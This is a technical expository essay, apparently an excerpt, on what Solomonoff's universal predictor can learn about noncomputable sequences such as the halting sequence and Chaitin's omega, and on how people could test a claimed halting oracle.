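M meets the condition whenever the true source is computable because, by dominance, M assigns a positive fraction of any probability the source assigns. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses this to explain how a finite observer can learn that all ravens are black. If the true source produces only black ravens, the probability a dominating predictor assigns to "all ravens are black" tends to one. Likewise, if the blocks contained 1, 2, 4, 8 ones and so on, M would become practically certain that there will always be another zero.

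With Busy Beaver blocks, the true source gives probability one to a single noncomputable sequence. M gives that sequence probability zero, as it does the halting sequence, so absolute continuity fails. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging, so no amount of data can bring all of M's long-run beliefs into line with the truth. The distance is 1 after every observation, because M always gives probability zero to the actual rest of the sequence.

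An agent can forecast well even if its distance from the truth stays at 1, and ordinary statisticians are often in this position. QuantEcon considers an agent who spreads belief smoothly over every possible bias of a coin, so that each exact value has probability zero. If the true bias is 0.65, the agent assigns probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65, and the distance stays at 1 forever. Yet the agent's forecast for the next flip converges to 0.65, and few people would say that the agent has failed to learn about the coin. Dai's objection therefore requires both a failure of merging and an event that people might care about, such as a box being reliable or a process ever producing another zero.

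Forecasts of the near future can improve without absolute continuity. In *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996), Lehrer and Smorodinsky defined a weaker kind of merging that considers only events in the near future and allows lapses if they become rare. According to the 2016 thesis, it is enough that the predictor's average extra log loss per observation, compared with the true source, tends to zero. A predictor can meet this condition even if it gives the true sequence as a whole a probability of zero.

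Log loss does not directly score beliefs about the unbounded future. Another zero would settle whether one will ever come, but no finite run of ones could show that none will. Dai later asked in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* whether M might be good enough for practical purposes even if it lacks what people would consider correct beliefs. The answer depends on whether such beliefs affect decisions, and Dai devised a betting game with Busy Beaver numbers to argue that they do.

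## Which noncomputable patterns the inductor can learn

M predicts almost every bit of some noncomputable sequences correctly, but does no better than a coin flip on others. One can tell these cases apart by calculating M's total loss on the sequence.

If a program of ℓ bits prints a string that begins with x, then M(x) is at least 2^−ℓ, the chance that coin flips produce that program. M's total loss on x is therefore at most ℓ bits. A single program prints all of a computable sequence, so ℓ stays fixed as x grows, and Hutter uses this to show that M learns every computable sequence. For a noncomputable sequence, the program has to get longer as x grows, and M's loss depends on how quickly it does.

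### The halting sequence

Suppose someone knows only that exactly 400,000 of the first million programs halt, and wants to find out which ones. They can run all the programs in parallel until 400,000 have stopped. The rest will never halt, so the number of programs and the number that halt are enough to compute the full million-bit record.

A number up to a million takes about 20 bits to write, so the two numbers take about 40. In general, the K of the first n bits of the halting sequence is at most about 2 log₂ n, plus lower-order terms. Some of the extra bits mark where each number ends, and a bound on K(n) in Hutter (2007), *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, allows about 9 bits per number for this. The instructions for running and counting the programs add a constant. If they take 500 bits, M loses fewer than 600 bits in a million rounds, while a forecaster that always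 assigns probability one half loses a million.

Even 40 bits is more than necessary. A program that prints more than n bits predicts the first n just as well, so it can use the next power of two in place of n. A power of two takes very few bits to specify, so only the count of halting programs still needs many. For a million rounds, the two numbers and their markers then take about 30 bits instead of 57.

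M achieves this low loss by relying on one computable hypothesis after another. Consider the programs that contain the limit 2^20 and a guess at how many programs up to that limit halt. If the guess is too low, the program stops waiting too early and lists some halting programs as nonhalting, which the data eventually contradict. If the guess is too high, the program waits forever and prints nothing, so it contributes nothing to M. Only the correct guess yields the right bits all the way to the limit. Beyond the limit, M has to rely on programs with a limit of 2^21, which are about one bit longer, so the bound on M's total loss rises by about one bit each time the number of rounds doubles.

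### Why no algorithm can do the same

A computable forecaster can't copy this method, because it can't determine which silent programs will stay silent forever and which are only slow. In 1968, the computer scientist Janis Barzdins proved a lemma that makes this difficulty precise. The lemma concerns enumerable sets, whose members a machine can list one after another. The set of programs that halt is an example. The record of such a set is a bit sequence whose i-th bit is 1 if i is a member and 0 otherwise.

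Daylight, Koolen-Wijkstra and Vitanyi (2009), in *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, state the lemma in two parts. First, for any enumerable set, some program of at most log₂ n bits, plus a constant, prints the first n bits of the record when given n. Second, there is an enumerable set for which, under any computable time limit t, every program that does this within the limit has at least c_t · n bits, where c_t is a positive constant that does not depend on n.

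The second part applies to forecasters because a low loss would provide a short description. If a computable forecaster loses L bits on a string, a data compression method called arithmetic coding turns its forecasts into a description of about L bits, from which a decoder can recover the string in a computable time. So on the record of Barzdins's set, every computable forecaster's average loss stays above some positive level. That level depends on the forecaster, and there may be better and better forecasters with lower and lower levels.

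Whether this also holds for the halting sequence depends on how one numbers the programs. In an ordinary programming language, a short piece of code can take a number i and halt if and only if i is in Barzdins's set. If the language lets a program include i as raw data, programs consisting of this code and some i make up a fixed fraction of all programs of a given length. The halting sequence then contains the record of the set, spread out by no more than a constant factor, and no computable forecaster can bring its average loss on the sequence to zero.

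But someone could also number the programs so that positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on list every program in the language, while every other position holds a program that halts at once. This halting sequence is still noncomputable, yet a forecaster that assigns a 1 probability one half at the powers of two and probability one everywhere else loses only 20 bits in a million rounds. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) similarly finds that, for algorithms designed to solve the halting problem for most programs, the fraction of unavoidable errors depends on the choice of universal machine.

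In Dai's story about the alien black box, M predicts the box's answers almost perfectly if the scientists ask about the programs in order, even though it assigns zero probability to the claim that the box is always right. With an ordinary numbering of the programs, M also beats every computable forecaster by a margin that grows without limit, which is more than Yudkowsky claimed for it. However, nobody can run M, and Barzdins's lemma applies to any computable approximation of it.

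### Chaitin's omega

The halting sequence is easy for M because it contains very little information per bit. Chaitin's omega contains the same information much more compactly. Someone who knows the first n binary digits of omega can compute the running total that approximates omega from below until it reaches the number those digits form. Any program of n bits or fewer that is still running at that point will never halt, because halting would add at least 2^−n to the total and take it above omega. Twenty digits of omega can therefore answer as many as a million halting questions. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) describes omega as storing the information in the halting set as densely as possible.

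The digits of omega are Martin-Löf random, which means they pass every statistical test an algorithm could carry out. *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability* (Hutter, 2003) gives an equivalent definition by Levin, in which a sequence is random with respect to a source μ if and only if there is a constant c such that M(x) ≤ c · μ(x) for every string x that begins the sequence.

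For a fair coin, μ(x) is 2^−n when x has n bits. Taking logarithms shows that M loses at least n − log₂ c bits on the first n digits of omega. By the regret bound, M loses at most a constant more than a forecaster that always assigns probability one half to each bit, which loses n bits. M's total loss therefore stays within a constant of n bits, or about one bit per digit, however long the sequence runs.

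Someone with a halting oracle could predict every digit of omega without loss. For each digit, they could write a program that approximates omega from below and halts if the total ever exceeds a chosen number, then ask the oracle once whether it halts. After a million digits, their total loss would be a million bits lower than M's. This doesn't contradict the regret bound, because no algorithm can make the same forecasts.

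M predicts omega no better than coin flips do, apart from a bounded gain, even though M is not computable either. This follows from Levin's criterion, because M's forecasts are weighted averages of its hypotheses' forecasts. Anyone who could calculate M exactly could use its values to solve the halting problem and then compute omega, but M's forecasts are not produced by that procedure.

Omega therefore shows that a sequence can be definable without being learnable. One sentence defines every digit, but a person who understands it and follows an algorithm can gain only a limited number of bits over guessing.

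M's total loss on omega is close to that of a coin-flip forecaster, but this doesn't guarantee that its forecasts converge to one half. Solomonoff's theorem proves convergence for almost every sequence of coin flips, and omega might be an exception. In 2003 Hutter noticed a gap in the textbook proof that M converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) reports that convergence can fail on such sequences, although some versions of M may always converge on them.

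### A coin with a noncomputable bias

Omega is much less of a problem for M when it is the bias of a coin. If a coin lands on 1 with a noncomputable probability r, the true source is not one of M's hypotheses.

But Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule that predicts well without using r. If k of the first n tosses were 1s, the probability that the next toss is a 1 is (k + 1)/(n + 2) under Laplace's rule. After 65 ones in 100 tosses, the probability is 66/102, or about 0.647. A short program can carry out this rule whatever the value of r.

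Hutter's 2007 paper compares Laplace's rule with a forecaster who knows r. The expected excess loss of the rule over n tosses, in bits, is at most

½ log₂(n/2π) + ½ log₂(1/(r(1 − r))),

plus a term that shrinks to zero. For a bias near 0.65 and a million tosses, this comes to about 9.7 bits. M includes Laplace's rule, so M's expected excess loss is at most 9.7 bits plus the length of the shortest program for the rule. By comparison, the forecaster who knows the bias loses about 934,000 bits, because the tosses themselves are unpredictable.

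The excess loss is small because the data determine the bias only slowly. After n tosses, the observed frequency typically differs from r by about 1/√n, so a million tosses determine only about the first ten binary digits of r. The later digits have almost no effect on the data, and a coin whose bias matches r to a few more than ten digits fits about as well as the true one. M contains such a coin as a hypothesis because its bias can be a fraction with finitely many digits.

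Under mild conditions, Hutter's bound also covers sources with several unknown constants, each of which adds about ½ log₂ n bits to the bound. For a physical law with twenty noncomputable constants, the bound for M would be about 200 bits over a million observations, plus a fixed amount, so it hardly matters for such laws whether the constants are computable.

More generally, Hutter shows that if any computable forecaster predicts a noncomputable source well, M does too. Predicting well here means that the expected excess loss grows more slowly than n. When the bias is computable, M eventually does better than Laplace's rule, because M's excess loss stays below a fixed bound while the rule's keeps growing.

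### Convergence at every toss

For a noncomputable bias r, M's total excess loss of about ½ log₂ n bits is small but grows without limit, so the argument that proves Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not show that M's forecasts converge to r.

That argument limits how often M can make large errors. Suppose the shortest program for Laplace's rule is 100 bits long. Then M's forecast is expected to miss r by 0.1 or more on at most about 3,800 of the first million tosses. Each time the number of tosses quadruples, this limit rises by about 35. Large errors must therefore become extremely rare, but the bound allows them to continue forever.

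The mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked in *two questions about solomonoff induction* whether M's forecasts converge to a noncomputable bias with probability one. One reply suggested that M would come to rely on a computable approximation to r. The best approximation would balance the length of its program against the loss from its inaccuracy, which is proportional to the number of tosses, so it would get closer to r as the data grew. The commenter couldn't prove this, because other hypotheses might fit accidental patterns in the tosses. Another commenter pointed to Laplace's rule and guessed that its total excess loss would be finite, but according to Hutter's analysis it grows logarithmically.

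If M's only hypotheses were coins, one for each computable bias, its forecasts would converge to r. The evidence against any bias that differs from r grows in proportion to the number of tosses, and computable biases can be arbitrarily close to r. The difficulty comes from M's other hypotheses.

Those hypotheses can affect M's forecasts at particular moments even when the data are very simple. Hutter shows that after n ones in a row, M assigns probability 2^−K(n) to a 0 coming next, up to a constant factor. Since K is much lower for 2^20 than for a typical number of that size, M assigns a higher probability to a 0 after 2^20 ones than after most nearby numbers of ones. These spikes eventually shrink to zero because a sequence of ones is computable. With a noncomputable bias, the bound on total loss doesn't rule out large errors that recur at rare moments.

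However, Solomonoff's theorem itself answers Garrabrant's question for almost every bias. Laplace's rule defines a computable distribution. Picking a bias uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and then tossing a coin with that bias generates data from it. On such data, the theorem implies that M's forecasts converge to those of Laplace's rule with probability one, and the rule's forecasts converge to the bias. M can therefore fail only for a negligible set of biases.

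A bias picked at random is almost certainly noncomputable, so M's forecasts converge to the bias for almost all noncomputable biases. But the argument doesn't identify the exceptions, if there are any, so it can't establish that M's forecasts converge for a particular bias such as omega.

### A computable pattern in part of the data

Sometimes only part of the data follows a pattern. Suppose every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. In his 2009 list, Hutter remarked that any child would soon predict the even-numbered bits, but that nobody knew whether M would.

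*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) points out that learning to classify images has the same structure. The data might be a series of pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by the correct label. A simple rule may give the label for each picture even if no computable distribution generates the pictures.

The regret bound doesn't settle in general whether M learns the copying pattern, but it does when the odd bits come from a fair coin. A forecaster that gives one half on the odd bits and copies on the even bits loses one bit per pair. M's expected loss on each odd bit is also at least one bit, so by the regret bound its expected total loss on the even bits is below a constant, and its forecasts on them converge.

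But if the odd bits are the halting sequence, M predicts them much better than this forecaster does, so the comparison allows M to do worse on the even bits. M's total loss is only logarithmic, because a program needs only a short addition to print every bit twice. But a logarithmic loss grows without limit, and the bound allows M to keep incurring part of it on the even bits.

### What the normalised predictor learns

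The answer depends on a detail in the definition of M. Because some programs stop printing, M assigns some probability to the data ending, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than one. Solomonoff also defined a normalised version, which divides both probabilities by their sum.

Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised predictor learns the copying pattern, whatever the odd bits are. Their theorem covers any rule that either predicts the next bit or abstains, provided that a program that always halts can apply it. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions and all are correct, the probability the normalised predictor assigns to the predicted bit tends to one.

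The proof compares the probability of a wrong bit with that of the right one.

1. Take the programs that print the data so far and then a wrong bit where the rule makes a prediction. A machine can check a program's output against the rule and cut it off at the first violation.
2. After the cut, these programs behave like programs that print a finite string and halt. So M gives the data followed by the wrong bit about the same probability, up to a constant factor, as the chance that a random program prints exactly that string and halts.
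3. Changing the last bit of a string changes the length of its shortest program by at most a constant. The chance in step 2 is therefore about the same, up to a constant factor, for the data followed by the right bit.
4. On every infinite sequence, the chance that a random program prints exactly the first n bits and halts becomes negligible compared with the chance that its output merely begins with them. M gives the latter probability to the data followed by the right bit, so the ratio of wrong to right tends to zero.

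Step 4 relies on a result that Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky had communicated to Lattimore and colleagues privately.

The theorem also holds for some rules that finish only on the data that actually occur. Suppose the data are a series of programs that each print at least one bit, with each program followed by the first bit it prints. The normalised predictor learns to forecast these output bits, even if no algorithm could have chosen the same programs.

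The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it does not limit how many even bits the predictor might get wrong before it starts predicting them well. Lattimore and colleagues ask whether the length of the rule's program limits the total error, as the length of the source's program does in Solomonoff's theorem.

They also suspect that the theorem fails for rules that abstain by running forever. For example, a rule could run the i-th program and predict a 1 if it halts. On the halting sequence, this rule predicts every 1 correctly and gives no answer at the zeros. M's total loss on this sequence is low, so M must forecast most of the ones well, but the theorem doesn't establish that M's forecasts on the ones converge.

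### Where the unnormalised predictor fails

Without normalisation, M can fail to converge even on the copying pattern. Lattimore and colleagues prove this by constructing data that M repeatedly predicts will end.

The construction begins with a finite string z. For a chosen number n, a machine builds z one bit at a time while approximating M from below. Whenever it finds that M gives more than 2^−n to the string so far followed by some bit, it appends the opposite bit. Each step rules out more than 2^−n of M's probability, so there are fewer than 2^n steps. When the process ends, M gives at most 2^−n to z followed by either bit.

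However, M gives z itself a much higher probability, at least about 2^−K(n), because a program that contains n can carry out the procedure and print z. For n = 100, K(n) is around 13 bits, so M gives any further bit after z a probability of only about 2^−86, ignoring a constant factor, and puts almost all of its probability on the data ending there.

Lattimore and colleagues then join infinitely many such strings into one sequence, each time choosing n large enough to outweigh everything before, and write every bit twice. The result follows the copying pattern, but at infinitely many even bits M assigns a substantial probability to the data ending, so its probability for the copied bit does not converge to one.

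This failure has little effect on a user who only wants to guess the next bit. M assigns its missing probability to the data ending, rather than to the wrong bit. Normalisation does not change the ratio between the two bits' probabilities, so M eventually always gives the copied bit a higher probability than its opposite. A user who always picks the likelier bit therefore makes only finitely many mistakes on the even bits.

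### Coin flips alternating with an adversary's bits

Garrabrant's second question is whether M can learn a random pattern that covers only part of the data. A fair coin determines the odd bits, and an adversary who sees all the bits so far but not the future ones chooses the even bits in a noncomputable way. M learns the pattern if its forecasts for the odd bits converge to one half.

The proof for the copying pattern does not extend to this case. It needs a rule that a wrong bit violates, so that a machine can cut off the output at that point, and a coin flip can't violate such a rule. Lattimore and colleagues list extending their theorem to patterns that involve chance as their first open problem, and they expect it to take a different approach. Someone who replied to Garrabrant mentioned their paper but saw no proof for either question. A later commenter asked for links to the solutions,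 but the thread contains none.

The regret bound does rule out some adversaries. If the adversary always chooses the bit to which M assigns the lower probability, M's loss is at least one bit on each choice and, on average, at least one bit on each coin flip. M's total loss can exceed one bit per round only by a constant, so its expected excess loss on the coin flips stays below that constant, and its forecasts for them converge to one half.

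The same reasoning applies if some computable forecaster predicts the adversary's bits as well as M does, to within a constant. A program could combine this forecaster with a forecast of one half for the coin, and M must predict at least as well as the combination, to within a constant. An adversary could therefore disturb M's coin forecasts forever only by choosing bits that M predicts better than every computable forecaster, by a margin that grows without limit. The halting sequence shows that such bits exist, but not whether an adversary could use them to disturb the coin forecasts.

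### The growth of complexity

Whether M can achieve a low average loss on a sequence depends on how fast the sequence's complexity K grows with its length n. Hutter's 2005 paper states that M's total loss on a string of n bits differs from the string's K by at most a multiple of K(n), which is roughly log₂ n or less. Divided by n, this difference tends to zero as n grows, so M's average loss tends to zero if and only if K/n does.

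M's total loss stays below a fixed bound on every computable sequence and grows without limit on every noncomputable one, though it can still be tiny compared with n. *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity* treats this slow growth as a quantitative difference between computable sets and sets that a machine can only enumerate.

Other sequences fall between the halting sequence and omega in how much M loses on them. If every tenth place holds a digit of omega and the rest hold zeros, M loses about 100,000 bits in a million rounds. It learns the zeros, but the other bits remain as unpredictable as coin flips. For data that involve chance, the relevant quantity is how much more M loses than the true source, which is why a noncomputable bias does so little harm.

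The same halting oracle can produce data that M predicts almost perfectly or data that M predicts no better than coin flips, depending on the questions. If the scientists in Dai's story ask about programs in numerical order, M loses perhaps a few hundred bits in a million answers. If they instead ask whether the running total for omega ever exceeds a certain number, and choose each number so that the answer gives omega's next digit, M loses a million bits.

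## What evidence could reveal an oracle

People given a box like the one in Dai's story can only ask it questions and compare its answers with what they learn in other ways. The idea that visitors from space might supply such a device is older than the story. In *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007) quote a 1958 version by the logician Martin Davis and ask how anyone could test the makers' claims.

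### Checking a single answer

If the box reports that a program halts, people can confirm this by running the program until it stops. If it reports that a program never halts, running the program can refute the answer but not confirm it, because a program that is still running might stop later.

Running a program can't show that it never halts, but sometimes a proof can. Mathematicians can prove this for many programs, including any that only repeats a loop. But no sound proof system can prove it for every program that never halts. If one could, a machine could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching for a proof that it never halts, because eventually either the program would halt or the search would find a proof.

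Even a correct answer of "halts" may take longer to confirm than any deadline the testers can calculate. Leitsch and colleagues prove that no computable function of a question's length limits the length of the shortest proof that the program halts. If one did, a machine could check every proof up to that length and, if none showed that the program halts, conclude that it never does. So if the box says that a program halts and it is still running after a thousand years, the testers can't tell whether the box was wrong.

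The testers might also ask the box to state the number of steps. They would then eventually detect every mistake, because they could refute a false "never" when the program stops and a false number once the program has run for that many steps. This fails if the box displays the digits one at a time and never reaches the last one, because the testers then never have a complete number to check.

### Passing a finite test

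Leitsch and colleagues suggest assembling a test set of programs, some already proved to halt and others proved not to. One wrong answer would refute the claim that the box is always right, but a full set of right answers wouldn't verify it, because a lookup table containing those answers would do equally well. People can read an ordinary computer's program and prove that it works for every input, but they can judge a box of unknown design only by the cases they have tried. Still, if the box took no longer to answer questions with long proofs than questions with short ones, it would behave differently from any known proof system.

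Unanswered questions make a better test. One is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Suppose the box outputs that the search for a counterexample never halts, and mathematicians later prove the conjecture. The box's makers could not have copied that correct prediction from human mathematics, although they might have proved the conjecture themselves.

*The Myth of Hypercomputation*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, argues that nobody can really know that a machine is a halting oracle, because finitely many finite measurements can't verify that it solves the halting problem. Davis attributes this argument to the logician Dana Scott. One reply, *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*, asks whether a sceptic would reject the machine's answers even after people had used and checked them without finding an error. A response with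 the same title doesn't rule out accepting the answers, and says that when no possible experiment can decide between two theories, people have to choose on less compelling grounds.

Scott's argument proves less than it seems to. Finitely many observations can't verify that all ravens are black either, yet people accept many such generalisations. To show that the claim about the box is a special case, a critic has to point to something other than the finiteness of the evidence, which both claims share.

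### Ruling out ordinary machines

Testers can rule out any particular ordinary explanation of the box with a single question. Suppose they suspect it contains a known program, O, that always gives an answer. They ask only about programs that print a single bit if they halt, and the box has to say which bit. If a program never halts, either answer counts as correct. A halting oracle can do this by checking whether the program halts with a 1.

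As in Turing's proof, the testers then write a program, N, that prints the opposite of O's answer about N. Because O always answers, N always halts, and O is wrong about it. If the box correctly predicts N's bit, the box does not contain O. The same construction works for every ordinary program, so no ordinary machine can pass every test of this kind. An answer is wrong only if the program halts and prints the other bit, so the testers will discover any wrong answer if they run the program long enough.

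The box could be running any of infinitely many programs, so no finite series of questions can rule them all out. The test also takes at least as long as O itself. If an impostor searches through every proof up to some astronomical length before it answers, nobody could wait for N to finish. If the box answers within a millisecond, the testers might use physics to argue that no ordinary machine could have done that much work so quickly. They would still have to consider whether its makers had done the work in advance and stored the results.

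### Questioning a more powerful machine

Testers can sometimes check an answer that they could not have found themselves. Leitsch and colleagues give an example using graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. When the box outputs "isomorphic", it can also display the relabelling. When it outputs "not isomorphic", the testers can check the answer with the following procedure.

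1. They secretly pick one of the two graphs at random.
2. They shuffle its labels and show the result to the box.
3. The box says which graph they picked.
4. They repeat this with new random choices.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a capable box is right every time. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph could have come from either, so the box can only guess. Its chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

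Computer scientists call such a procedure an interactive proof. Interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Some of these problems probably take an impractical amount of time to solve, but the testers' share of the work stays manageable.

The box cannot prove in the same way that it solves the halting problem if the test limits the number and length of the messages, because only finitely many conversations are then possible. An ordinary computer can work through all of them and find the replies most likely to satisfy the testers. Given enough time, it has at least as good a chance of passing as a halting oracle.

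For the same reason, no such test can separate true claims that a program never halts from false ones. Suppose the box could usually convince the testers of a true claim, and nothing could usually convince them of a false one. A machine could then calculate the best possible chance of convincing them that a given program never halts, and so decide whether it halts.

Passing a test with a deadline would still be impressive, because the ordinary computation might take longer than the universe will last. Leitsch and colleagues distinguish a strong hypercomputer, which computes something that no Turing machine can, from a weak one, which solves a computable problem much faster than any Turing machine can. A finite test does not strictly verify even a weak hypercomputer, because the definition concerns how the time grows as the questions get longer without limit.

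### A sheet of omega's digits

M only has to predict the results of the tests, whether or not they prove that the box is an oracle. In 2011 one critic argued that M would fail even at this, using a variant of Dai's story in which the aliens sell a sheet of paper instead of a box. The sheet supposedly lists the first thousand binary digits of omega. People verify the first few quickly, and over the next generations they verify a few more. The critic held that because omega is random, M would go on giving each new check a 50% chance of agreeing with the sheet, while people would become more confident.

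But M can use the sheet if the sheet is in its data. Suppose the data contain the sheet's thousand digits, followed by the digits that people work out for themselves as checks. Omega's randomness makes the digits on the sheet unpredictable, but it doesn't prevent someone who has read the sheet from predicting the checks. The rule that the checks agree with the sheet is short and computable. A forecaster that uses this rule can give each digit on the sheet a probability of one half and then predict every check with certainty. If all the checks agree, its total loss is 1,000 bits.

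If the program for this forecaster is 20 bits long, M's total loss on the sheet and the checks together is at most 1,020 bits. On omega's digits, M can beat guessing by at most a fixed number of bits. If that number is 10, M loses at least 990 bits on the sheet, which leaves at most 30 for all the checks combined. M loses at least one bit each time it gives an agreeing check a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 30 times, even if people eventually check all thousand digits.

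This bound is not very informative if people check only a dozen digits, because M could give each digit a 50% chance and lose only 12 bits. A mixture of two forecasters gives a better idea of how quickly M might learn. One forecaster trusts the sheet and has a weight of 2^−20. The other treats both the sheet and the checks as coin flips and has a weight of 2^−12. The weights shift as they did between "fair coin" and "always 1". After eight agreeing checks, the mixture gives the next check a 75% chance of agreeing, and after fifteen, about 99.6%.

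A person who starts with odds of 256 to 1 against the aliens being honest, and who expects the sheet to contain random digits if they aren't, assigns exactly the same sequence of probabilities. M may start with different odds, but it can learn from the checks, contrary to what the critic thought.

However, people could not keep checking omega's digits forever. Gregory Chaitin proved that any fixed set of sound axioms settles only finitely many of them. There might therefore be too few checks to overcome a strong initial bias against the sheet, whether M or a person started with that bias.

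### Two orbs and a box

Suppose that two orbs floating in space both emit the digits of omega, and that the data alternate between them. M cannot predict the first orb's digits, but a short program can predict the second's by copying the first's. If that program is 20 bits long, M loses at most 1,000,020 bits on a million digits from each orb. A predictor that treated the orbs as unrelated coin flips would lose two million bits.

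The normalised predictor does better still. The probability it gives to the second orb's next digit tends to one, by Lattimore and colleagues' theorem on copying patterns. But the same would happen if the orbs shared any other random sequence, so the predictor learns that the orbs agree, not that they emit omega.

A person could test whether the digits are omega's by calculating the running total that approaches omega from below. If the total ever exceeds the number that the orb's digits form, the digits are wrong. But if the orb's number is too high, the total stays below it forever, just as it would if the digits were correct, so the person may never discover the mistake. Similarly, people can detect some wrong answers about halting but not others.

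The reasoning about the sheet also applies to a halting box whose answers people later check. Suppose people eventually learn the outcome for 1,000 of the programs they asked about, and the best available algorithm loses half a bit on each outcome when it doesn't use the box. A forecaster could use this algorithm to predict the box's answers, losing 500 bits, and then copy each answer as its forecast for the outcome, losing nothing more if the box is right. If this forecaster's program is 40 bits long, M loses at most 540 bits in total. A forecaster that used the same algorithm to predict the answers and the outcomes separately would lose 1,000 bits.

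This bound covers the answers and outcomes together, so if M predicts the answers better than the algorithm does, the bound allows it to lose more than 40 bits on the outcomes. For the normalised predictor, the theorem on copying patterns gives a guarantee about the outcomes themselves. If people keep checking answers forever and the outcomes always agree with the box, the predictor's probability that the next outcome will agree tends to one.

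However, the programs whose outcomes people learn are not a fair sample of all programs. They either stop within the time available or can be proved never to stop. A device that was right about these programs and wrong about all the others would produce the same record as a true oracle. M's predictions would depend on it just as much, and so would those of people who had only the record to go by.

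### Grades of testability

Whether a computable agent could do better has an exact answer. In *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, Kelly and Schulte (1995) study how well an algorithm can test a theory when no algorithm can derive the theory's predictions. In their framework, a test method reads an endless sequence of data and repeatedly outputs "true", "false" or nothing. A reliable method must succeed on every possible sequence. Kelly and Schulte distinguish several grades of success.

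| Grade | What the method must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable with certainty | Eventually announce "true" for good if the hypothesis is true, and never if it is false | A 1 will appear |
| Refutable with certainty | Eventually announce "false" for good if the hypothesis is false, and never if it is true | Every bit is a 0 |
| Verifiable in the limit | Settle on "true" if and only if the hypothesis is true | Only finitely many 1s will appear |
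| Refutable in the limit | Settle on "false" if and only if the hypothesis is false | Infinitely many 1s will appear |

A method that succeeds in the limit may change its answer any finite number of times before settling on the correct one, and no one ever has to know that it has settled.

Kelly and Schulte prove that the hypothesis "this record is the halting sequence" is refutable in the limit but not verifiable in the limit. A computer can run all the programs in parallel and track the first one on which the record disagrees with the runs so far. If the record is right, each disagreement disappears when its program halts, and the computer withdraws its answer of "false", at least for a moment, before turning to the next disagreement. If the record is wrong, the computer eventually reaches a disagreement that never disappears and settles on "false".

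The proof that no algorithm can verify the hypothesis in the limit shows how a machine could use such an algorithm to print the halting sequence.

1. Suppose that a method settles on "true" when it reads the halting sequence, and on no other sequence. Let n be the point after which it always says "true" on the halting sequence.
2. A machine draws the tree of all possible records, with two branches at every bit. It cuts off a branch whenever the method fails to say "true" somewhere after point n.
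3. The halting sequence is the only infinite branch that survives. Since each bit has only two possible values, all the branches that start with a wrong bit are gone by some finite depth.
4. To find any bit of the halting sequence, the machine extends the tree until all the surviving branches agree on that bit. No machine can do this for every bit, so there is no such method.

The result applies to any agent that follows an algorithm, including people if their reasoning is computable. If such an agent would settle on accepting a genuine halting box, it would also settle on accepting some faulty one. Someone who believes that all ravens are black until they see one that isn't will end up with the right opinion in every possible world, but no algorithm for forming opinions about a halting box can guarantee that.

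This weakens Dai's premise that enough evidence could persuade people that they live in a noncomputable world. They might be correctly persuaded, but no algorithm they could follow would persuade them in exactly the worlds where the box works. Someone can reply that it is enough to be right in the worlds one considers likely, rather than in every possible world.

### Refutable theories with noncomputable predictions

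The proof depends on each observation having finitely many possible values. Kelly and Schulte show that if an observation can be any whole number, an algorithm can refute a theory with certainty even when the theory makes a definite prediction for every observation and no algorithm can derive those predictions.

A simple case is a box that reports, for each program, the exact number of steps it runs before halting, or zero if it never halts. No algorithm can work out what a correct box will report next. Yet a computer can test each report by running the program, and will eventually detect any error. Kelly and Schulte use the same idea to build a theory whose predictions can't even be defined in the language of arithmetic. Alongside each noncomputable bit, the theory predicts a number that helps a computer check it.

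A computer can't test the theory that a box is a halting oracle by deriving the box's answers and comparing them with the data. It has to run the programs and wait to see whether one halts after the box reported that it wouldn't. If the box reports a zero, meaning "never halts", for a program that halts after a billion steps, the data contradict the theory immediately, but the computer can't detect the error until the program stops.

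Bayesian updating does not allow this delay. A Bayesian must give a hypothesis zero probability as soon as the data logically contradict it, even if no algorithm could discover the contradiction. Kelly and Schulte prove that for their extreme theory, no Bayesian whose probabilities can be defined in arithmetic will both approach certainty whenever the theory is true and approach zero whenever it is false. M's probabilities can be defined in arithmetic, so the result covers M, and giving M's programs a halting oracle would not help.

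A simple algorithm thus passes a test that M fails. But the test concerns opinions about a whole theory, and log loss doesn't depend on those opinions. Kelly and Schulte also point out that each such Bayesian succeeds with probability one according to its own prior, and they leave readers to decide whether demanding success on every sequence is too strict.

The theorem about whole-number observations does not apply to the halting box when the observer receives bits. A running time then arrives digit by digit, so each observation has only finitely many possible values, and a faulty box may never finish reporting the time. The test with programs that print a single bit avoids this problem by requiring less of the box. It doesn't specify what the box must answer when a program never halts, so many different records satisfy it. A computer can refute the claim that a box always passes if the claim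 is false, even though no ordinary machine always passes.

### A theory that nobody can apply mechanically

People would probably have more evidence than a record of the device's answers. A physical theory might also explain how the device works, and they could test that theory elsewhere. In *Computability and Physical Theories*, first published in 1986, Geroch and Hartle (2018) consider what physics would be like with a theory whose predictions no algorithm can compute.

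Geroch and Hartle imagine a theory that predicts a noncomputable number as the result of an experiment. In base three, the number's n-th digit after the point is 1 if the n-th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. The prediction is definite, and physicists can test it by measuring the quantity and checking whether the result is close enough to the number. But they have no general procedure for calculating the number. They might calculate it to within 10% after some work, need a new mathematical method to get within 1%, and need further ideas for 0.1%. Geroch and Hartle think this would be undesirable but "merely an inconvenience" for physics.

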